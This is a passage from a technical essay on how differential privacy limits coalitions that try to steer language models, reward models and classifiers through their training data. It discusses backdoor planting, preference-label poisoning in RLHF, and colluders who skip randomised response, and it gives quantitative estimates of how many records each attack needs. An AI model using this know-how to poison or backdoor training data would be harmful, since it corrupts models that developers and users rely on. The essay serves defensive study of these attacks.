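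*VaultGemma* points out that fine-tuning a model with DP doesn't erase what it memorised earlier, so calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security. A privacy budget also doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will weaken a backdoor planted earlier, although further clean training did weaken one in an experiment by Souly and colleagues. In the user-level experiments of Chua and colleagues, the DP guarantee likewise covers only the fine-tuning, because they started from GPT-2, which OpenAI had pre-trained without DP.

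Google pre-trained VaultGemma with DP, which limits how far a coalition that supplied pre-training records can steer the model. Other developers can't weaken that limit by changing the model, provided that they don't use those records again. But a coalition that supplies fine-tuning examples faces no such limit unless the developer also fine-tunes with DP.

When pre-training and fine-tuning are both private, a coalition can contribute data to both, and the factors that bound its influence in each stage multiply. If it contributes k₁ sequences to pre-training at ε₁ and k₂ records to fine-tuning at ε₂, the basic theorem gives a combined factor of e^(k₁ε₁ + k₂ε₂), and each stage also adds a δ term. For example, five sequences in VaultGemma's pre-training data at ε = 2 and three records in fine-tuning at ε = 1 would give a factor of e^13, or about 440,000.

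VaultGemma's guarantee covers only what happens after Google has prepared the data. Before the private training began, Google filtered the documents, decided how often to repeat each source, and reused a tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) that it had built without DP. If a coalition's pages influenced any of those choices, or shifted the sequence breaks in other people's documents, they could affect many more sequences than the coalition wrote.

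## Reward models trained on private preferences

After fine-tuning a language model on examples, developers often train it further on people's judgements of its answers. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), lets a fairly small group of annotators shape how a chatbot answers everyone else. Differential privacy can limit their influence, but the size of the coalition it constrains depends heavily on whether the privacy unit is a label, a whole comparison or a person.

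### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a team of about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. They ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model gives any answer a score that predicts how much people will like it.
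3. OpenAI trained the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the model of step 1.

A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons between two answers, and a ranking of nine contains 36. If r(a) is the score of answer a, the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer a to b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

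Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores 2 points higher than another is preferred 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible.

The third step can magnify a small change in those scores. If the step 1 model gives answer a with probability π₀(a), the ideal result of step 3 is a model that gives it with probability proportional to

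π₀(a) · e^(η·r(a)),

where η is larger when the penalty is weaker. At η = 10, adding 0.3 to an answer's score multiplies its odds against any other answer by e^3, or about 20.

### Where developers add the noise

Randomised response adds noise to the labels before the developer sees them, as in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025). In *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, Chen and Tan (2024) add Gaussian noise inside a statistical method that estimates scores from how often each answer won. They find that with large datasets the noise doesn't weaken their bound on the method's mistakes. For neural networks, developers usually add noise to the gradients, and they then have to decide which of the three steps need it.

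An earlier approach, described in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023), applied DP to all three training stages, each on a separate part of the data, with ε between 1 and 8. Nobody could contribute to more than one part, so each person's ε was that of a single stage. Under the basic group privacy theorem, a coalition gains nothing by spreading its members over the three parts, because k is still the coalition's total number of records.

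The noise lowered rewards considerably at strict privacy budgets. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to summarise Reddit posts, using 179,000 comparisons for the reward model. At ε = 2, the summaries received an average reward of 1.14, compared with 1.49 without privacy. At ε = 1, the average was 0.40, below the 0.51 the model had reached after step 1.

In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) add noise only when training the reward model. They rely on the post-processing rule, under which anything computed from a differentially private result keeps the same privacy guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't use the private data again.

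The rule follows from the limit on expected payoffs. Let G(r) be the probability that step 3, starting from reward model r, produces a language model that the coalition wants. If step 3 uses no private data, G depends only on r. Since G also lies between 0 and 1, it counts as a payoff, and the limit for k records applies unchanged to its expected value, however strongly step 3 magnifies differences in the scores.

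The condition about private data is easy to violate. InstructGPT's contractors wrote example answers as well as ranking the model's answers, and OpenAI built the reward model from the model it had fine-tuned on those examples. A privacy guarantee covering only the rankings would not have limited how much a contractor could influence the reward model through the examples.

Wu and colleagues explain that making only step 3 private doesn't work with standard accounting either. Much of DP-SGD's guarantee comes from most batches leaving out any given record. If the reward model isn't private, its scores make every batch in step 3 depend on every comparison, so the accounting can't include that part of the guarantee.

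### Privacy in the reward model alone

Cho and Sun protect each comparison as a whole, including the prompt, both answers and the label. Their reward model scores an answer with a weighted sum of d features that a frozen language model extracts from it, and training adjusts only the weights. If no answer's feature vector is longer than L, no comparison's gradient is longer than 2L, so a developer can choose a clipping length that rarely shortens a gradient.

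They trained with δ = 0.00001 on 32,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless answers. They then used 8,000 other comparisons to check how often each method gave the higher score to the answer people had preferred. One rival method makes both the reward model and the later training private. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. The last column of the table follows from the basic theorem.

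| ε | Private reward model only | Private reward model and later training | Private DPO | Largest k before the δ term reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.9% | 53.0% | 51.9% | 22 (0.07% of comparisons) |
| 1 | 59.4% | 52.9% | 51.9% | 12 (0.04%) |
| 2 | 59.7% | 52.8% | 52.0% | 6 (0.02%) |

The comparison between methods is rough because, for the other methods, Cho and Sun used the language model's probability for each answer as its score, and those methods also trained a different set of parameters. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so even the best private model learned only a modest amount about people's preferences. But tightening the privacy budget from ε = 2 to ε = 0.5 lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and raised the size of the largest coalition that the theorem constrains from six comparisons to 22.

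Theory suggests that a developer could go much further. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Cho and Sun prove that the final model falls short of the best possible one by at most

ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²),

where n is the number of comparisons. The first term is the ordinary error from limited data and the second is the cost of privacy. With 32,000 comparisons, the second stays smaller than the first until ε drops to 1/√n, or about 0.0056. At that budget, 1/ε is 179 comparisons.

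The formula also applies to a coalition that holds a fixed share s of the data. Such a coalition has k = sn, so the developer needs ε = 1/(sn) to keep kε at 1. The privacy penalty then becomes ηd·s², which grows with the number of features d but not with the size of the dataset n. For a coalition with 1% of the comparisons and η = 1, the penalty is 0.0007 with 7 features and 0.2 with 2,000. The missing constants could change these figures a lot, and the proof assumes that people's preferences follow a weighted sum of the features.

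Cho and Sun's method can also skip step 3. For each prompt, a public model writes N answers and the private reward model picks the one it scores highest. This sets a second limit on steering, independent of the noise. If the public model gives the coalition's preferred answer with probability q, that answer is among the N candidates with probability at most N·q. If q is one in a million and N is 32, even a coalition that fully controlled the reward model could raise the answer's probability only to about 1 in 31,000.

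The same dependence on the candidates can hurt honest training. When Cho and Sun asked for a businessman's phone number, the method returned an invented number when it had two or four candidates and a refusal when it had eight or more.

### Averaging each user's labels

Cho and Sun's unit is one comparison, however many comparisons a person judges. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, make all the labels of one person the unit, and treat the prompts and answers as public. Each step of their algorithm, AUP-RLHF, runs as follows:

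1. Draw a random batch of users.
2. Average the gradients of each user's labels, so that every user supplies a single gradient.
3. Count how many pairs of users have gradients no more than a distance τ apart. If the count, after adding noise, is below four-fifths of the maximum, stop training.
4. Remove outliers. Keep any user whose gradient lies within 2τ of at least two-thirds of the batch, drop any user within 2τ of less than half, and decide by chance in between.
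5. Average the remaining gradients, add Gaussian noise in proportion to τ, and adjust the reward model.

The benefit comes from step 2. If users have broadly similar preferences, the average over m labels varies about √m times less from user to user than a single label does. The developer can then choose a small τ and add little noise. Ordinary clipping needs enough noise to hide a gradient of the full length C, even if no user's gradient is unusual.

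Zhang and colleagues measure error as the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. For n users, leaving out constants and logarithms, the part due to privacy is at most

d√d / (√m · n · ε),

while no user-level private method can guarantee less than √d / (√m · n · ε). The two differ by a factor of d, so a better algorithm might exist. Both formulas favour recruiting more people over collecting more labels from each. Doubling the number of users halves the error, whereas achieving the same with extra labels takes four times as many per user. A developer who doubles the number of users can also halve ε at no extra error, which roughly doubles the coalition that the guarantee constrains and so keeps its share of the users the same.

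In the experiments, δ was 0.00001 and ε was 3 or 8. One task, writing positive film reviews, used 2,500 users with 10 labels each. The other, summarising Reddit posts, used 1,800 users with 50 labels each. AUP-RLHF did better than the three other user-level methods on both. But at ε = 3, GPT-4 preferred each private method's summaries to those of the model before RLHF in less than half of comparisons. With the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, AUP-RLHF won 39% of these comparisons at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8.

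Training on preferences therefore improved that model only at ε = 8. At that level, the basic theorem constrains coalitions of at most two people (0.11% of the users), who have 100 labels between them.

A stricter privacy budget would also remove much of the algorithm's advantage. With 50 labels per user, Zhang and colleagues report noise of 0.19 at ε = 8, compared with 0.75 for a method that clips each user's average gradient. At ε = 1, the figures are 2.43 and 2.40.

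The privacy proof covers only ε below 1, so the stated budgets of 3 and 8 rest on accounting software and not on the theorem. The proof's printed formula also makes the noise grow with ε, when it should shrink. This is probably a misprint, because the noise in the experiments does shrink as ε grows.

### Fifty labels or one annotator

Suppose each annotator labels 50 comparisons and the developer trains the reward model with a privacy budget of (1, 0.00001). If the unit of privacy is one label, a single annotator is a coalition of size 50. The basic theorem gives no useful bound beyond 12 records, which is less than a quarter of her labels. A Gaussian curve doesn't provide a useful guarantee either, because at μ = 0.27 it allows 50 records to move an outcome by more than 13 standard deviations.

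If the privacy unit is one person, all of her labels count as a single record, and the theorem limits the influence of coalitions of up to 12 people with 600 labels. The limit is weak near that size, since even a Gaussian curve would allow ten people to shift an outcome near even odds by 82 percentage points.

A label-level guarantee could give each person the same protection, but the budget for one label would have to be about (0.02, 0.00000012).

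The table sets the 12 people against four groups. The averages assume that everyone in a group did an equal amount of work.

| Group | People | Judgements per person | Twelve people as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors | about 40 | about 825 rankings | 30% |
| *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) | 1,500 | about 46 scored answers | 0.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, summaries | 1,800 | 50 labels | 0.7% |
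| Zhang and colleagues, film reviews | 2,500 | 10 labels | 0.5% |

Thirty per cent would be strong protection, but a developer couldn't achieve it in practice with 40 contractors. At the same ε, the error formula for AUP-RLHF gives about eleven times as much error from privacy for 40 people with 825 judgements each as for 1,800 people with 50 each. Data from 1,800 people wasn't enough to train a useful summariser even at ε = 3. PRISM, which collected opinions from deliberately diverse participants, has a more suitable number of people, but the 12 would be less than 1% of them.

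With an item-level guarantee at the same budget, the theorem would constrain 12 rankings by one InstructGPT contractor, or 1.5% of that person's work. If the unit were a single comparison, one ranking of nine answers would exceed the limit.

Honest annotators had much less individual effect than these bounds allow. OpenAI split its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the training groups. Leaving out about eight people made little difference because the others had similar preferences. A coalition, however, would deliberately choose labels that the others would not have given.

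### Training again on the same people's data

Developers often repeat steps 2 and 3, collecting comparisons of the newest model's answers each time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI trained at least four successive reward models, each on all the labels collected by then. An early annotator's labels were therefore used to train every later reward model.

Under the simplest rule, the budgets of the rounds add up. If R rounds each use a person's data at ε, that person's total is Rε, and the factor for a coalition of k such people becomes

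e^(k·R·ε).

Four rounds at (1, 0.00001) give a total of (4, 0.00004), which reduces the largest coalition the theorem constrains from 12 people to three. Someone who joins for the last round takes part in only one round, so early annotators could have more influence than late ones.

The loss is smaller if each round has a Gaussian curve, because every round draws fresh noise. The total μ then grows in proportion to √R, so four rounds double it. Raising the probability of an outcome from one in a million to one half would then take at least nine people instead of 18.

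These totals matter only if the earlier reward models affect the final one, as they did in OpenAI's summarisation project. The data for its second reward model included 1,426 comparisons between a reference summary and one that the first reward model had picked from eight candidates. A coalition in the first round could thus influence which summaries other people judged in the second. To avoid the multiplication, a developer can use each person's labels in only one round, but each reward model then has less data.

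### Texts that a coalition writes

Label privacy doesn't limit what a coalition achieves through texts its members write. It is therefore a poor fit for PRISM, whose participants chose their own topics and wrote their own messages, and for InstructGPT, where contractors wrote some prompts and customers supplied others.

In a linear reward model, flipping the label on a comparison changes the gradient by exactly x, the difference between the feature vectors of the two answers, whatever the current weights are. An annotator can therefore decide whether to push the weights along x, but the texts determine x. If a coalition wants a chatbot to praise a certain brand and no comparison mentions it, labels alone will teach the reward model little about the brand, but a member who also writes prompts can mention it in every one.

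OpenAI accepted up to 200 prompts from each customer. If annotators ranked nine answers to each prompt, a customer who submitted 200 would appear in 7,200 comparisons. Cho and Sun's guarantee does cover the text, but under it that customer would count as a coalition of 7,200.

A developer who wants to limit the influence of everything a person supplies has to treat that person's text and labels as one user-level unit. Clipping each user's whole average gradient, as Chua and colleagues did with emails, has this effect. Zhang and colleagues present the guarantee for AUP-RLHF as one for labels, but the proof also seems to allow any change in a user's gradient, so it might extend to text.

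### What outlier removal adds

The fourth step of AUP-RLHF may well defend against coalitions. Suppose that the honest users in a batch of 50 have nearly identical gradients and that five coalition members push hard in another direction. Each member's gradient is close only to those of the other four, so the algorithm drops all five.

A careful coalition would stay within 2τ of the honest users. Its five members could then shift the batch average by up to 5 × 2τ / 50, or 0.2τ. With ordinary clipping they could shift it by up to 0.2C, which is more if τ is smaller than C. But the algorithm also scales its noise in proportion to τ, so the shift is about the same relative to the noise, and the privacy guarantee depends only on that ratio. As with the published average, the coalition may achieve much less than the theorem allows, but proving this would take a separate analysis of how the algorithm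 treats several coordinated users.

The removal also has drawbacks. It can exclude honest people with unusual preferences, who are often the reason for collecting opinions from a varied group. It also lets a coalition sabotage training. In the same example, a coalition of six instead of five would lower the share of close pairs to 79%, just below the threshold, and the algorithm would stop unless the noise raised the count enough to pass.

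### Poisoned comparisons

Research on attacks gives some idea of how many comparisons a coalition needs when training doesn't use DP. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes attackers who flip existing labels from those who add new comparisons. It cites a theoretical result that the number of added comparisons needed to mislead RLHF grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

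This differs from the finding of Souly and colleagues that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model of any size they tested. One possible reason is that honest comparisons counteract a general change in preferences, whereas ordinary text contains nothing that contradicts a nonsense trigger phrase. The theory may also be too simple. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies attacks that add comparisons to RLHF and DPO training data, but it assumes linear or log-linear models and leaves open whether such attacks are feasible in general.

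If attackers do need a fixed share of the comparisons, and that share is 1%, they would need 320 in Cho and Sun's experiment. The strictest privacy budget in that experiment constrains the effect of at most 22 comparisons. Keeping kε at 1 for 320 comparisons would require an ε of about 0.003, lower than any Cho and Sun tested.

An attack on a single topic can be much smaller. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a dishonest training platform that finds the comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels. The reward model then learns the wrong preferences for that topic.

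Annotators could concentrate their labels on one topic if they could choose their tasks. Suppose 1,800 people label 50 comparisons each, and 600 of the 90,000 comparisons concern one political party. Twelve people could label all 600. If the developer assigned tasks at random, the same twelve would label about four of them. The privacy guarantee is identical in both cases, so random assignment is a separate protection, and it takes very little effort.

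Checking for disagreement would probably not expose coalition members. In OpenAI's summarisation project, annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time. Someone who reversed five of her 50 labels would lower her expected agreement by about four points, to 68%, but with 50 labels, chance alone moves the rate by about six points.

Collecting three labels for each comparison and taking the majority would only slightly reduce the dishonest annotators' influence. One dishonest annotator decides the result whenever the two honest ones disagree, which happens 28% of the time. With random assignment, the twelve dishonest annotators would decide about 1 comparison in 180, compared with 1 in 150 when each comparison has a single label.

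## Preference labels randomised before they are collected

Cho and Sun's method and AUP-RLHF both rely on a developer who sees people's true labels and adds noise afterwards. Contributors who don't trust the developer with their true labels can use randomised response instead, but it limits a coalition's influence only if the members' labels are actually randomised.

### Flipping labels and correcting for the flips

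Write a label as +1 if a person prefers answer A and −1 if they prefer answer B. Randomised response keeps the label with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise reverses it. At ε = 1 it keeps 73% of labels, and at ε = 0.1 only 52.5%. Keeping a label is e^ε times as likely as reversing it, so each label has a guarantee of ε with δ = 0.

The flips pull every average towards zero. At ε = 0.1, if everyone preferred A, the received labels would average only about 0.05 instead of 1. The developer corrects for this by multiplying the average by

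c(ε) = (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1),

which is about 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1. The corrected figure has the right expected value, but the multiplication also enlarges the random error from the flips.

*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) extends the correction to linear reward models with d features, under label DP. The paper changes the training objective so that, averaged over the flips, the objective leads to the same weights as training on the true labels. Chowdhury et al. made this change because their error bound for the more obvious method, choosing the weights that make the flipped labels most likely, holds only when ε is above a certain threshold.

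*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) gives this correction in a form that is easier to picture. With labels of 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, the developer trains as if every received 1 were e^ε/(e^ε − 1) and every received 0 were −1/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 0.1, these values are 10.5 and −9.5.

For n comparisons, the error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove is proportional to

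c(ε) · √(d/n).

Matching the error of training without flips would take c(ε)² times as many comparisons, or about 4.7 times as many at ε = 1 and 400 times as many at ε = 0.1. The paper also proves that no method using locally randomised labels can do much better, unless people's preferences can be very lopsided. When a trusted developer adds the noise centrally, the extra error from privacy shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Central noise also gave smaller errors than randomised response in simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 artificial comparisons.

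### Who flips the labels

Suppose a trusted server receives everyone's labels, randomly flips some of them and passes on only the results. Coalition members can lie about their preferences, but the server randomises their false labels in the same way as everyone else's. The group privacy theorem therefore applies to the labels they submit.

The actual limit is tighter because each label has its own noise, unlike in DP-SGD, and the labels that the noise reverses cancel some of the others. The guarantee therefore weakens roughly in proportion to √k instead of k. At ε = 0.1, 100 labels can shift the probability of any outcome by at most about 38 percentage points, whereas the basic theorem would allow more than 99.

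Under local DP, each contributor's device randomly flips the label, so a coalition member can skip this step and send +1 every time. The developer can't tell that the label wasn't randomised, and multiplies it by c(ε) along with the rest.

An honest person who prefers A sends a label with an expected value of 1/c(ε). After the correction, this adds 1/n to the average over n contributors. A colluder who always sends +1 adds c(ε)/n, as much as c(ε) honest people who prefer A.

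Suppose 10,000 people compare two answers, A and B. Of these, 9,900 are evenly split and 100 colluders want A to win. The table shows the corrected share of people who appear to prefer A.

| | No flips | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share for A, server flips | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Expected share for A, colluders skip the flip | 50.5% | 51.1% | 60.0% |
| Typical random error (standard deviation) | 0 | 1 point | 10 points |
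| Chance that A appears to lead, server flips | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Chance that A appears to lead, colluders skip the flip | 100% | 87% | 84% |

At ε = 0.1, the colluders move the expected share by ten points instead of half a point. In a contest this close, stronger privacy doesn't make them more likely to decide the winner, because the random error grows along with their influence. It does change how much they gain by cheating. With a server, moving from ε = 1 to ε = 0.1 removes most of the coalition's advantage, while colluders who skip the flip keep nearly all of theirs.

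In a larger population, stronger privacy can let a coalition reverse a result that it could otherwise barely affect. Suppose there are a million people, of whom 10,000 are colluders who all report A, and 46% of the others prefer A. Without flips, A would receive 46.5%. If the colluders skip the flip, A's expected share is 47.1% at ε = 1 and 56.0% at ε = 0.1. The typical random error at ε = 0.1 is only one point, so the coalition can almost always reverse the result. Collecting more data reduces the random error but not the influence of a coalition that holds a fixed share of the labels.

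### Corruption before and after the flip

Reward models have the same weakness. With the corrected labels of 10.5 and −9.5, reversing a received label changes a linear reward model's gradient by 20 times as much as it would if labels were not randomly flipped.

Zhou and colleagues analysed how randomising the labels affects the final language model, for both RLHF and DPO. Their attacker inspects all the comparisons and changes up to a share α of the labels, either before the random flips, which is equivalent to lying about a preference, or after them, which is equivalent to skipping the flip. If the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space, the attacker adds an error of at most a constant times α by changing labels before the flips, and at most c(ε) · α by changing them afterwards.

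Both are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the second attack always does more harm. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the factor c(ε) is unavoidable under this condition, as it is for simple averages. Without the condition, their bounds grow with √α, and they suspect that a better analysis could reduce the factor to √c(ε).

They also ran an experiment with GPT-2 Large and 1,697 artificial comparisons, each between a cautious and a risky answer to a financial question. They made a random 10% of the labels wrong, either before or after the flips, and trained the model with a corrected version of DPO. Another language model then compared its answers with those the model gave before preference training. At ε = 1, the trained model won 69.6% of these contests when the corruption came first and 65.4% when it came last. At ε = 0.5, the figures were 64.4% and 58.6%. Results varied between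 runs by about five points at ε = 1, so the difference there could be due to chance, but by only about three points at ε = 0.5.

The order of corruption and randomisation matters partly because flipping a wrong label makes it right again. At ε = 0.5, about 40% of the labels are wrong if corruption comes first and 44% if it comes last. A real coalition could do more damage than this test suggests by choosing which comparisons to corrupt.

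*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same order effect without assuming a linear model. With central noise, it finds that the harms from privacy and corruption add up. The usual training loss can grow without limit when a label contradicts a confident prediction, so the method uses a bounded squared error instead. This limits the damage from a wrong label, but the bounds are still worse when corruption comes after the flips.

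### People who supply many labels

With randomised response, a developer can guarantee ε-differential privacy to a person who supplies m labels by randomising each label at ε/m. At ε = 1 and m = 50, that is 0.02 per label, so the device keeps a label with probability 50.5% and otherwise flips it. The correction factor is then 100.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this scheme makes poor use of the extra labels. Their error bound is proportional to

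c(ε/m) / √(nm),

which grows roughly in proportion to √m. At ε = 1, the bound with 50 labels per person is about 6.5 times as large as with one, so a developer would do better to collect a single label from each person. AUP-RLHF avoids this by adding noise centrally to each person's averaged gradient.

The scheme also gives colluders far more influence. Suppose 1,800 people give 50 labels each, and everyone outside a coalition of twelve is evenly split between two kinds of answer. If the twelve skip the flips and always favour one kind, its expected share rises from 50% to 83%. With one label per person at the same ε, they could raise it by only 0.7 percentage points.

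Accepting a small δ reduces the problem, because the flips are independent. For a per-person guarantee of (ε, δ) = (1, 0.00001), the factor falls from 100 to about 50, which is still far more than the 2.2 for a single label.

A developer could also look for people whose labels are too consistent. The 50 labels received from an honest person look almost random, so 50 labels for the same brand would be obvious. But a colluder could send 30 labels for the brand and 20 against it, a split that often arises by chance. After the correction, this colluder would still count for as much as 20 honest people who always favoured the brand.

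### What a better protocol can change

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) showed in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that, for yes-or-no data, a better protocol can reduce this weakness by at most a constant factor. Their result covers protocols in which each person sends one message, however the developer combines the messages. Every ε-private way of reporting a yes-or-no answer is equivalent to randomised response followed by further processing. A coalition of k people can therefore cause an error of about c(ε) · k/n, in addition to the error of about c(ε)/√n that the flips already cause.

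The developer can't filter out the false labels, because an honest population could have produced the same data. In the example with 10,000 people at ε = 0.1, the 9,900 evenly split contributors send an average of 4,950 labels for A, and the 100 colluders bring the total to 5,050. A population in which 60% honestly preferred A would also send 5,050 on average. No statistical method can reliably tell the two cases apart from the labels alone.

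This also means that a small minority can outweigh everyone else. If all the honest contributors prefer B, colluders who skip the flip can bring the corrected average to a tie once their share of the population reaches

(1 − e^(−ε)) / 2.

This is 32% at ε = 1 and 4.8% at ε = 0.1, compared with 50% if nobody flips labels. At the earlier example's budget of 0.02 per label, it is 1%.

The problem gets worse with more than two options. Chowdhury and colleagues also cover the case where people pick the best of K answers, for which the correction factor is (e^ε + K − 1)/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1, this rises from 2.2 for two answers to 6.2 for nine. Cheu and colleagues show that even with the best protocols, the total error a coalition can cause grows roughly in proportion to √d/ε when estimating how often people choose each of d options.

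Other protocols are much easier for colluders to manipulate, although they are just as accurate when everyone is honest. The most resistant protocols give each contributor very little choice over what to send. In one of them, a public random process assigns +1 or −1 to every option for each contributor, who applies randomised response to the sign of their preferred option and sends only the result. In a variant, contributors draw the signs themselves and send the whole list. With d options, colluders can then make up d entries instead of one and can cause about √d times as much error, or ten times as much for 100 options.

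Some protocols use public randomness to divide people into groups and ask each group a different question. The protection that Cheu and colleagues prove for this design assumes that the attacker recruits colluders before learning who is in which group. An attacker who knew the groups first could recruit colluders who would all be asked the same question.

### Making sure that devices flip the labels

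Because no local protocol removes the weakness, Cheu and colleagues recommend enforcing the randomisation where manipulation is a concern. One option is software attestation, in which a device proves it is running the approved program. This requires trusting whoever makes and certifies the device, and the developer has to exclude people whose devices can't supply the proof.

Cryptography can instead let the contributor and the developer randomise the label together, so that neither controls the result. In a simple version for ε = 0.1, the contributor's device prepares 40 sealed messages, 21 with the true label and 19 with the opposite. The device proves that these counts are right without revealing which message is which, and the developer opens one at random. The developer receives the true label 52.5% of the time, as randomised response requires, and the contributor can't raise that chance.

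Verification requires extra computation and communication for every label. A privacy budget of 0.02 per label would take 200 sealed messages in this simple design, or 10,000 for a person with 50 labels. Verification doesn't stop anyone from lying about their preference. In the example with 10,000 people at ε = 0.1, it would reduce the colluders' effect on the expected share from ten percentage points to half a point, but the random error of ten points would remain.

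To reduce that error too, Cheu and colleagues point to methods that imitate central DP without giving the developer the raw data. A shuffler mixes everyone's messages so that the developer can't tell who sent which. This anonymity provides some of the privacy, so each device can flip fewer labels. If ε = 3 were enough for each device, the correction factor would be only 1.1. Contributors must trust the shuffler not to reveal the senders to the developer. Multiparty computation can go further. Several servers jointly calculate a noisy total without any of them seeing an individual label, but this takes more computation and the servers must not all collude.

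With central Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, the typical error in the same example would be about 0.14 percentage points instead of ten. Greater accuracy makes lies about preferences more effective in a close contest. The 100 colluders would still move the expected share by only half a point, but A would appear to lead 99.7% of the time, compared with 52% when a trusted server flips the labels.

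## Organised groups that plant a signal in their own data

Some coalitions consist of workers or customers who want a company's model to treat them better and have no other way to change it. *Algorithmic Collective Action under Differential Privacy* (Solanki, 2025) gives the examples of drivers who log in at the same time to influence how an app assigns jobs, and freelancers who edit their skill tags so a platform ranks their group higher.

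In 2023, Moritz Hardt, Eric Mazumdar, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Tijana Zrnic introduced a mathematical account of this practice, which they called algorithmic collective action. They found that a coalition with a very small share of the data can have a large effect on a model trained without differential privacy. Solanki and colleagues, who gave the example of the job applicants' formatting tag, tested how much harder it is for a coalition to influence the model when the firm trains with DP-SGD.

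### From a signal to a critical mass

Suppose a coalition controls a share α of the training records. Each record has features x, such as the text of a résumé, and a label y, such as a skill. The members agree on a signal g, a small change they can make to any features, and on a target label y\*. They replace every record (x, y) they control with (g(x), y\*).

The coalition succeeds when the trained model f gives the target label to people whose features carry the signal. Its success rate is

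S(α) = Pr[f(g(x)) = y\*],

where x comes from a randomly chosen person in the ordinary population. The critical mass is the smallest α at which S(α) reaches a chosen level, which Solanki sets close to 100%.

The method is the same as planting a backdoor and requires control over labels as well as features. Solanki notes that labels are much harder to change in practice. For example, a freelancer can choose her own skill tags, but a patient can't choose the diagnosis in her medical record.

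### Tests on four datasets

The experiments used text, images and tables. The last column shows how many records the smallest coalition controlled, at 3% of the data.

| Dataset | Model | Signal | Smallest coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 résumés, labelled with ten kinds of IT skill | DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model | A rare dash character after every 20 words | about 900 |
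| MNIST, 50,000 handwritten digits | ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained from scratch | A 2 × 2 patch in the corner, or a faint grid | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 small colour photographs | ResNet-18, pre-trained on similar photographs | The same patch or grid | 1,500 |
| Bank Marketing, 7,888 bank clients | A network with one hidden layer | 50 added to one feature | about 240 |

Solanki kept 5,000 images of each digit from MNIST's 60,000 training images, so 1% is 500 images. The coalition wanted the model to classify every marked image as an 8 on MNIST and as a ship on CIFAR-10. A model that ignored the signal would still appear to succeed about 10% of the time on these two tasks, because about a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class. For the bank clients, whom Solanki balanced between two classes, that rate would be about 50%.

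Solanki trained models without privacy and with differential privacy, using six values of ε between 1 and 15, three clipping lengths and δ = 0.00001. For each setting, the coalition's share ranged from zero to 51% in steps of three percentage points. Solanki ran every combination three times, producing 1,026 models for each dataset and signal.

A smaller ε raised the critical mass on all four datasets and at every clipping length. It also did so on the two image datasets with automatic clipping, which rescales every gradient to roughly the same length. Solanki and colleagues present these results as curves and don't list the critical masses. Their steps of three percentage points are also too coarse to locate a critical mass below 3% precisely.

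In an earlier poster, *Algorithmic Collective Action Directed at Fair and Private Learning Algorithms*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues report that without DP, a patch on about 0.1% of the MNIST images (50 or 60 images) was enough for nearly complete success.

The critical mass depends on the signal as well as on ε. On CIFAR-10, the grid required a substantially smaller coalition than the patch, although the two signals also changed pixel brightness by different amounts. Solanki did not search for the best possible signal, so a more skilful coalition might need fewer records.

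The simulated members all applied the signal perfectly, which real people seldom manage. A less disciplined coalition would need more members. *Sync or Sink* (2025) reports that coordination errors can reduce a coalition's success rate from 100% to just under 60%. In one case, a coalition with twice as many members but four times as much error did worse than the smaller one.

The effect of DP also depends on how strict a budget the firm chooses. Solanki lists an ε of 2 to 16 per user per day for Apple's data collection and 19.61 for redistricting data from the 2020 US census. These budgets are for collecting and publishing statistics, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the experiments, but most are closer to the loose end of the experimental range, where DP raised the critical mass least.

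### Coalitions too large for the theorem

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the basic group privacy theorem gives no limit on the influence of groups larger than 12 records. The smallest MNIST coalition has 1,500 records, 125 times as many. At ε = 15, the theorem covers only a single record. A Gaussian privacy curve wouldn't give a useful limit either, because at ε = 1 it would still allow 1,500 records to move an outcome by about 400 standard deviations.

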